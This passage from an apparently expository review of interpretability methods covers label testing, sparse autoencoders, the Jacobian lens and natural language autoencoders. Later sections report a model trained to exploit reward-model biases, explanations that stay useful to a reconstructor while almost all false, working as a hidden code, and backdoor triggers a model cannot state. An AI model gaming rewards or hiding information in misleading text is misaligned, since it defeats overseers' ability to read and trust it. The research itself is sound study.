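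Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. Resetting one block shows whether an effect depends on that block, and testing a partly trained network shows whether the effect appeared late in training. Randomly rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, shows whether individual neurons matter.

The test needs some adapting for single labels, because latent 500 in an SAE for a random network has no special connection to latent 500 in an SAE for the trained one, so the two can't be compared as a pair. T could instead be the number of features in a layer whose best label passes a cut-off. The random networks could also supply the cut-off, for instance the match score that only 5% of their features exceed. A feature below that cut-off might still have a correct label, as the "papers" latent did, but the label would not be evidence that the network had learned the concept.

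### Knockoffs

Another way to create a baseline is to compare each feature with a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies this method, known as model-X knockoffs, to SAE latents. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but they carry no additional information about the concept under study. A real latent that is no more useful than its knockoff has no demonstrated connection to the concept.

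Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M and looked for those related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A regression model predicted the sentiment from all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs at once. Each latent then received a score:

W = size of the latent's weight − size of its knockoff's weight

For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

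(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate. With q at 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. For that to happen, no more than 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which only roughly approximates latents that are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only about 5% of the inputs.

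Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry task-relevant information and that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% is too strong, because a latent for place names would not be expected to predict sentiment, and a useful latent may fail the test if another one contains the same information. The study also tests association, not causation, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, and it doesn't assign labels. Its method could help with labelling if sentiment were replaced with a candidate concept, to find the features that carry information about that concept beyond what the others provide.

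### Which match scores notice a wrong label

A test against chance has the same blind spots as the score it uses. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we only examine the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" gets a perfect score because they all show animals, and if we only examine the dogs, "dog" gets a perfect score because they all activate the neuron. IoU gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

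Two checks of a match score start with a neuron and its correct or best-known concept, then corrupt the list of inputs to which the concept applies. The missing-labels test removes half of these inputs at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A good match score should fall in both cases.

The researchers ran the checks on image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the results for real models.

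| Match score | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| INVERT's AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
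| Correlation, using half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, using all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 scores passed. The other two were cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUC that works better for rare concepts.

INVERT's AUC barely changes when labels are missing. Suppose a neuron ranks all 50 images of a class above the other 49,950, for an AUC of 1. If we remove the label from 25 of the 50, there are now 49,975 images without the label. The remaining 25 still outrank almost all of them, so the AUC falls only to 0.99975. IoU, with the neuron's mask covering the original 50 images, would fall from 1 to 0.5. If we instead add 50 random images to the class, the AUC drops to about 0.75, so it is much more sensitive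 to a label that is too broad.

This fits Bykov and colleagues' finding that a single narrow class usually had the highest AUC. They added an option to require that a label cover a minimum share of images. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered 0.3% of the images. A broader label, for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

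Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. Correlation scored highest at 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.76 for INVERT's AUC. They consider passing the two checks a minimum requirement. IoU passes both, but using it with a very low cut-off will still result in poor labels being accepted.

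### Significant matches that describe little

A label should match a feature better than chance before anyone relies on it, but even a match far above chance can leave most of the feature's behaviour undescribed. A p-value measures the evidence that a connection exists, not how strong it is, and a large enough probe set makes even a tiny effect significant. If a concept applies to 5,000 of 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.51 has a p-value of about 0.02, although an image with the concept outranks one without it in only 51% of pairs.

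In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated Dalal and colleagues' procedure on another collection of scenes. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which also passed a Mann-Whitney test. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalk pictures and 0 on pictures for other labels. The "fence" neuron had a p-value of 0.0006, but its medians were 3.07 and 1.61, so a typical picture for another label activated it about half as strongly as a typical fence picture did.

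Descriptions of language-model neurons can have the same problem. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons from a small conventional language model and used each description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. It was right 56.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 61%). That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the descriptions were little help in predicting when the neurons would activate.

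Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this problem either. In the earlier ladder example with 100,000 probe images, the match would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 words and hundreds of thousands of features, even though only a fifth of the images that activate the neuron show a ladder.

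## Free-text descriptions and what they leave out

A test against chance can reject a bad label, but it can't supply a better word that isn't on the list. Free-text descriptions aren't limited to a list, but what they can express still depends on the examples the language model sees, its skill and the amount of text the method allows. Researchers have tried to measure how much such methods leave unexpressed, but human concepts might still describe some of what the methods miss.

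### Scoring a description by its predictions

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use what has become the standard procedure for SAE latents:

1. Collect texts that activate the latent at a range of strengths.
2. Have a language model write a description of what activates it.
3. Build a test set from texts that activate the latent, again at different strengths, and random texts as controls.
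4. Give the language model the description and have it predict which test texts activate the latent.
5. Use the accuracy of these predictions as the description's score.

This is called detection scoring. A variant converts the description and the test texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts are closer to the description than the controls are, so it needs no judge for the last steps.

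The information given to the describing model affects what it can describe. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, draw examples evenly from ten levels of activation, so that the description has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. They also give the model a list of the next tokens that the latent promotes. This should help with latents defined by their effect on the output, such as the alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues found.

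A high score means only that the description predicts activations in the test set. A latent can be easy to describe and still reveal little about the model. In one SAE, for example, a latent described as 'The term "often"' had an F1 score of 0.98.

The balance of the test set matters too. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, and the judge flags 90% of the texts that activate it and 10% of those that don't. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the judge is right 90% of the time. But among 100,000 ordinary texts, it would flag 90 that activate the latent and 9,990 that don't, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

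Pipelines generally use low scores to judge the SAE rather than to withhold the description. Karvonen and colleagues use these scores as one of eight measures for comparing more than 200 SAEs, and note that they often fail to distinguish between SAE designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses them to rank its design against three others. O'Neill and colleagues say low scores can indicate a poor decomposition. In all three cases, a bad description lowers the average score but stays attached to its latent.

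A pipeline could easily add a cut-off, such as withholding any description with which a judge classifies fewer than 59 texts correctly on a balanced test of 100. A judge who guesses gets 59 or more right only about 4% of the time. Passing would still be weak evidence, since latents from networks with random weights can also score well.

### Adding words to a fixed list

If many features are unmatched only because the list lacks a word, then a method that can invent words should find better labels for them. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, tested a method of this kind on image networks. For each neuron, LINE works as follows:

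1. Measure how strongly the neuron responds to real images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five best class names and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Have a small language model read the scoreboard and propose a new concept.
3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of that concept.
4. Score the concept by the neuron's average activation on the pictures, and add it to the scoreboard.
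5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then have the language model propose one broader concept that summarises the top three, and score that as well.
6. Return the concept with the highest score.

The ten starting names also get scores from generated pictures, so their scores can be compared directly with those of the new words. For one neuron, the best class names at the start included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either.

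On average, the winning label was a new concept for 25% of neurons, and for 44% in one case. This supports the idea that many features lack a good label only because the right concept is missing from the list. The starting list was short, though, and a list of 20,000 common words might already include "weightlifting".

The 25% should also be compared with chance. The scoreboard ends up with 10 starting names and 11 new concepts. If all 21 fitted a neuron equally badly, a new concept would score highest 52% of the time by chance. So a new concept scoring highest is not enough to show that the list lacked the right one. Tests on other images give better evidence. In one benchmark, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. The benchmark used the same image generator as LINE, but LINE stayed ahead when Zaigrajew and colleagues ran it with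 a different generator.

Another test, which used no generated images, measured the correlation between a neuron's activations over a whole dataset and another model's ratings of how well the label fits each image. LINE did best again, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. The ratings are imperfect, so these correlations somewhat understate the fit. Even so, the best available label can still predict very little of a neuron's activity across ordinary images.

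LINE also has no cut-off for how well a class name must fit, so the 25% is not a share of unmatched features. Some of the neurons in that 25% may have had a class name that fit well enough, and some of the others may have kept one that fits badly.

LINE can miss familiar concepts even though it has no fixed vocabulary. It failed to identify one feature that responded to graduation attire because the ImageNet names on its scoreboard were unrelated to the feature and gave the language model a poor starting point. LINE can also miss a concept that the image generator can't draw, and if a neuron responds to several things, it may explore only one of them.

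### Ranking the model's own words

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes a language model's activations using tokens the model can output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the method and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens reads the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates. Let h be this list at some layer and position in the text. A small change to h alters the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for the effect of each number in h on each number in the final layer. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

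J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in h)

The model already has a matrix, W, that converts final-layer activations into a score for every token. The lens uses it to convert h into a ranking of tokens:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The tokens at the top are those that h tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

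Averaging separates a direction's general tendency from its effect in one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 4 in one prompt and by 2 in another. Its average effect is 3, so "rabbit" will appear in the ranking. If it raises the score by 4 in one prompt and lowers it by 4 in another, the average is 0 and the lens shows no connection, even though the direction changes the score in both prompts.

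The rankings can reveal information that the model uses. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the ranking just before the answer. After they replaced the "Soccer" direction in the activations with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens ranks tokens for every activation, even when there is nothing for it to read. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly noise. The researchers noticed this partly by measuring how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens. The scores hardly peak in those layers, so this measure could be used to reject the rankings. It would not explain why they are noisy, though. The researchers point out that the early layers may not contain the kind of information the lens reads, or that the lens may be unable to read it there.

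### What lies outside J-space

Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors may be able to produce any activation. To get a meaningful measure of what the lens covers, the researchers limit how many vectors can be combined. They define J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights, usually no more than 25 vectors.

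The limit of 25 comes from comparing J-lens vectors with random directions. The researchers approximated an activation by adding vectors of each kind one at a time. In the median case, after about 25 vectors, another J-lens vector improved the approximation no more than another random direction did.

J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activation variance at any layer. Only a small fraction of SAE latents have directions that align with it, and the rest mostly track syntax and other low-level information.

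The researchers also recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. In the median case, only 6% to 7% of the variance in the resulting vector was in J-space, but that part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In a version of the sport experiment, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the parts outside J-space.

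These figures don't mean that 90% of the model's activity is beyond human concepts. The researchers obtained each concept's vector by naming the concept, and that includes the 93% of the vector that lies outside J-space. Syntax can be named too, even though "part of speech" is not a single token.

Claude can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, so it must keep track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, number tokens appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke lines. The information that guided the line breaks was outside J-space, even though it has an ordinary description, "number of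 characters in the line".

### Rebuilding an activation from text

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 replace the list of tokens with whole paragraphs. One copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes an explanation z, from which a second copy, the reconstructor, estimates h. Training minimises

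loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of h. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would need to think about to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This usually explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
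2. The verbalizer writes its own explanations and gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild h. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. By the end, the pair explains 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The loss does not require the explanation z to make sense, but the first stage keeps it readable. In some early runs without that stage, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

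Free-text descriptions can name concepts that a dictionary lacks. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An SAE had latents for individual biases but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The free-text autoencoder's explanations often named the general idea, even though neither method's training included documents about it. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its explanations could reflect what that model had learned as well as the activation.

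The verbalizer also writes several statements about every activation, and many are false. For the version trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about specific details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during the second stage of training, while reconstruction improved.

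Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the reconstructor could identify the false statements. They deleted one statement at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single statement. Statements that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

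### False descriptions that reconstruct well

A later experiment tested how false explanations can be while still allowing good reconstruction. The researchers trained two versions of a natural language autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changing only the summaries used in the first stage. One version started with ordinary summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Another Claude model then judged the statements in each version's explanations of 1,000 new texts.

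| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second version reconstructed the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were false. In the first version, the second stage of training improved reconstruction while making the explanations less accurate.

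Reconstruction can work even from false summaries, for two likely reasons. First, even these summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a lot for reconstruction. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last word, still explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, false statements can work as a code. If the verbalizer mentions Portugal whenever a text is about textiles and Japan whenever it is about cooking, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the country.

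Training did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of the second stage. Because the sentence was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. A false statement can still help with this if it varies with the text.

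The experiment used a small model and little training data, and even its ordinary version produced far fewer true statements than Anthropic's. Still, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more truthful text while explaining less of the variance (0.61). A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains information about the activation that this particular reconstructor can use, but not that a human reader would learn the same thing from it.

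Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording. It doesn't rule out the kind of code in the Portugal example, because the explanation would still be about Portugal after these changes.

Editing an explanation is a stronger check. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, had the reconstructor produce activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. This tests whether the reconstructor's use of a word matches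 the reader's, but each claim requires a separate experiment.

### What sparse autoencoders leave over

SAEs also leave out part of each activation x. Researchers call the difference between x and the SAE's reconstruction of it dark matter. A larger dictionary reduces this error, but earlier work on scaling found that it seems to level off above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the SAE's error a linear function of the activation x could predict. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), each the strength of one feature, and the dictionary contains only the first feature. The SAE returns (a, 0), and the error is (0, b). The linear rule "keep the second number" predicts this error perfectly. If the error depended on a × b, no linear rule would predict it well. We would therefore expect ordinary features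 that the SAE has not learned to produce linearly predictable error.

Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. The size of the error was even easier to predict. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same for SAEs with similar numbers of active latents.

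Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part. Llama 3.1 70B then described 1,000 latents from each, and detection scores were about five percentage points higher for the predictable part. Engels and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn. But the gap is small, and Llama could describe many latents from both parts, so much of what the first SAE left over had a describable pattern. Some of these latents may track only single tokens, as latents in random networks tend to do.

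Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting text. Adding back either part of the reconstruction error restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Later work found ordinary concepts that general-purpose SAEs had missed. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance, and a linear function could predict less of their error. Their latents included "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in auditory system". So at least some of the general-purpose SAEs' dark matter on medical text was medical vocabulary that their dictionaries were too small to include.

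Training data can have a similar effect even when an SAE is the best possible one for that data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out when such an SAE can leave a feature in its error permanently. This can happen, for example, when the feature varies widely while each latent in the dictionary is off. The paper also tests SAEs trained on web text on other datasets. The clearest sign of missing structure came from computer code, where some latents that respond to formatting or raw bytes in web text responded to whitespace. Whitespace in code is easy to name, but training on web pages does little to make an SAE represent it in detail.

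*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes two causes of dark matter, structure that suits a sparse dictionary poorly and errors in fitting the dictionary. The first could include information that is active on almost every token, which conflicts with the requirement that few latents be active at once. The review also notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities, so figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

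### Unexpressed or inexpressible

The three methods leave very different amounts unexpressed.

| Method | What it can use to express an activation | Share of variance left over | What would reduce the leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | A sum of about 25 single tokens | At least 90% | A higher limit on the number of tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | Under 500 tokens of text | 20% to 40% | More training |
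| SAE (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Usually fewer than 300 latents | At most 35% | A larger dictionary, or training on a narrower subject |

These shares come from different models and layers, so we can't use them to rank the methods. But the leftover seems to depend too heavily on the method to be a good measure of how much of a model lies beyond human concepts. Training a natural language autoencoder for another day and a half reduced its leftover on Gemma 3 27B from 62% to 29%, though Gemma itself did not change.

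What a method leaves unexplained may still be expressible in words. Suppose three unrelated features account for all the variance in an activation: "ladder" for 60%, "violin" for 30% and "position in the line" for 10%. A method that can express only "ladder" leaves 40% unexplained. Adding "violin" to its vocabulary cuts the leftover to 10%, and adding "position in the line" cuts it to zero. To show that a leftover is inexpressible, researchers would have to rule out descriptions that nobody has tried yet, which they can't do by testing one method with one limit.

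Some of what a description leaves out could still be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't describe some of the information in its own activations. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it. But a person who saw the trigger might describe it easily, so humans may have concepts for information that a model can't verbalize.

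Searching only the leftover could miss an alien feature, because the reconstruction may already include it. An SAE reconstructs activations from directions, not words, so it could learn an alien feature as one of its latents and reconstruct it perfectly. The feature would then count as explained variance, and the describing model would still write a label for it. A natural language autoencoder could also convey such a feature through false statements that its reconstructor has learned to decode.

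## Telling a coherent unnamed feature from noise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands of latents may contain a coherent feature that no human concept describes, alongside latents that follow no pattern. A strict check will reject the labels of both kinds, so we need evidence that doesn't depend on a label to tell them apart. Researchers have tested whether a feature's activating inputs visibly belong together, whether the feature recurs when the SAE is retrained, and whether altering it changes the model's behavior.

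### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use a test that needs no description:

1. Take four short texts that activate a latent to a similar degree.
2. Add an intruder, which is a text that activates other latents but not this one.
3. Highlight the activating tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
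4. Ask a person or a language model to pick out the intruder.
5. Repeat with new texts, and record how often the judge is right.

A judge who guesses will pick the intruder 20% of the time. If a latent responds to ladders, the intruder will be the only text without a ladder, and the judge can spot it without describing the common theme.

Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%. They treat the one in seven that scored below 30% as uninterpretable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of the judging when there are too many latents for people to judge.

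More rounds make a latent with no pattern less likely to pass by luck. In ten rounds, such a latent has about a 3% chance of reaching 50%, so more than 300 of 10,000 would pass at that threshold. In 50 rounds, the chance is about two in a million.

A latent that responds to a mixture of concepts can also pass an intruder test. If a latent fires equally often on ladders and violins, and the intruder is about a harbour, the judge can easily spot the harbour text when the other four texts all show the same thing (probability 1/8) or split two and two (3/8). When they split three and one (1/2), the judge has to guess between two odd ones out. Expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%, so a high score doesn't mean that the latent responds to only one concept.

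### Patterns that the judge cannot see

A more serious limit of intruder detection is that the judge must be able to see the similarity. A pattern that only the model tracks would look like noise. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly scored latents higher than Claude did, and took this as a good sign that language models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. It also means the test is likely to miss alien features.

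A judge can also miss ordinary features. Paulo and Belrose's texts were only 32 tokens long, so a judge would struggle to recognise a latent that tracks something much earlier in a document. Sun and colleagues' alphabet latents would also be hard to recognise because they concern the next token.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small model that converts texts into vectors, and measured whether texts that activated a feature lay closer to one another than to other texts. The resulting scores correlated only 0.48 with human accuracy in intruder detection. This method can detect only the similarities that the small model represents, so the small model still acts as a kind of judge.

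*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives a clear example of a missed pattern. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 141 latents, and 17 passed with an accuracy of at least 50%. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted passed 16 of the same 17, so the judge was probably relying on little else. Latent 329 failed with an accuracy of 42%, yet it fired disproportionately at sites where proteins bind zinc, a pattern biologists already have a name for.

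The judge's score also depended on how long its answers could be. On 20 control tests, each based on a single amino acid, it scored 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. A failed test may therefore reflect a problem with the judge rather than the feature, so it helps to run controls with known answers first.

A latent could pass this test even if the network had learned nothing. For example, Heap and colleagues found a latent that fires on "papers" in an untrained network, and it would be easy to recognise.

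### Recurrence across training runs

An SAE starts training from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If a latent reflects something in the model, we might expect an SAE trained with another seed to find it too. Comparing the two SAEs doesn't require a judge, so it could detect a pattern that nobody can see.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of one SAE with those of another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in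 a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

A latent that appears in only one of the two SAEs is not necessarily noise. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones had good descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

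In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing in another run. Most latents reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. The latents that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity. As a group, however, these latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

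A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but the highest similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67. No latent passes the 0.7 test, even though both SAEs have found the same structure and only divided it differently.

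Recurrence also depends on how researchers train the SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 latents were active at once, but almost none were when 256 were active. SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. In a test on artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, almost all among the most frequent.

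### Other dictionaries and other models

Features can also recur across dictionaries of different sizes or dictionaries trained on different data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, larger SAEs should find the same common features as smaller SAEs, plus rarer ones. The paper tests this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. When the SAEs were trained on different kinds of data, between 26% and 59% of features matched. If the theory is right, a rare feature may be missing from a dictionary only because the dictionary is too small.

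Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried to make recurrence more reliable by searching for the best latent values for each input before updating the dictionary. The encoder of an ordinary SAE estimates all these values in one quick calculation. Across two vision models and two language models, the similarity of matched directions from different seeds averaged 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average for six existing methods. Agreement between activations was 35.9% higher than their average. Compared with the best existing method on each measure, the gains were 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations.

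On artificial data, methods that were more consistent across seeds also recovered more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. Choi and colleagues note that consistency doesn't prove that a feature is real, since a method could make the same mistake every time. They tested only fairly small models.

Finding the same feature in a different model would be stronger evidence that it isn't an accident of training. But *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that a real representation may be specific to one model, so an alien feature need not recur. The paper also points out that two models could share a distinction that humans have no concept for, so recurrence isn't evidence that a human concept describes the feature.

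Using recurrence as a strict filter can exclude coherent features. In the protein study, 53% of the latents that recurred passed the intruder test, compared with 6.5% of the others, so recurrence was a good guide to which latents to examine first. But all four zinc latents fell below Jedryszek and Crook's cut-off for recurrence, as did one that responds to a known sequence in a family of enzymes.

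### Causal effect against matched directions

A feature can be coherent and recur in every run without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove the feature (ablation) or add more of it (steering) and measure how the output changes. With an unnamed feature, they don't know which behaviour to look for, but they can measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change.

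Almost any change to a model's activations will change its output somewhat, so a feature's effect has to be compared with a baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added directions of equal length to the model's activations and found that SAE directions had more effect than completely random ones. Completely random directions are a weak baseline, because they ignore that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between each pair as a random direction. Compared with this baseline, SAE directions had a larger or smaller effect depending on the type of SAE and how many latents were active at once.

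Other controls match different properties. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering directions with three kinds of random direction, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a control for general disruption.

| Comparison direction | What it has in common with the tested direction |
|---|---|
| Completely random | Length |
| Random, within the eight directions of greatest variation | Length, and the part of the space where activations vary most |
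| Difference between two artificial activations | Length, and the typical pattern of variation |
| Built from the same pairs of examples, with each pair's order reversed at random | The examples and the method of construction |
| Scaled to disrupt unrelated prompts equally | The amount of general disruption |

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering directions for behaviours the researchers chose in advance clearly outperformed controls that were matched for length, matched for general disruption, or built from shuffled labels. Researchers could test an unnamed SAE latent against the same controls. Where a control needs examples, they could pair texts that activate the latent with similar texts that don't.

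A weak effect from removing a feature is hard to interpret. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, possibly because other latents carried the same information. The researchers steered in both directions instead, but acknowledge that steering can push activations outside their normal range.

A strong effect can also mislead researchers if they select features for their effects. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which a program chooses which latents to swap so that, for example, a model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. An SAE whose decoder had to stay close to random directions scored 0.73, and a normal one scored 0.72. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, the program could find a combination that worked. This is a reason to choose a feature on one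 set of inputs and measure its effect on another.

### Testing recurrence by effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines recurrence with causal effect. Li removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed its closest match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output:

error = squared size of the difference between the changes ÷ squared size of the first change

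The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change points the same way as the first but is half the size, the error is 0.25.

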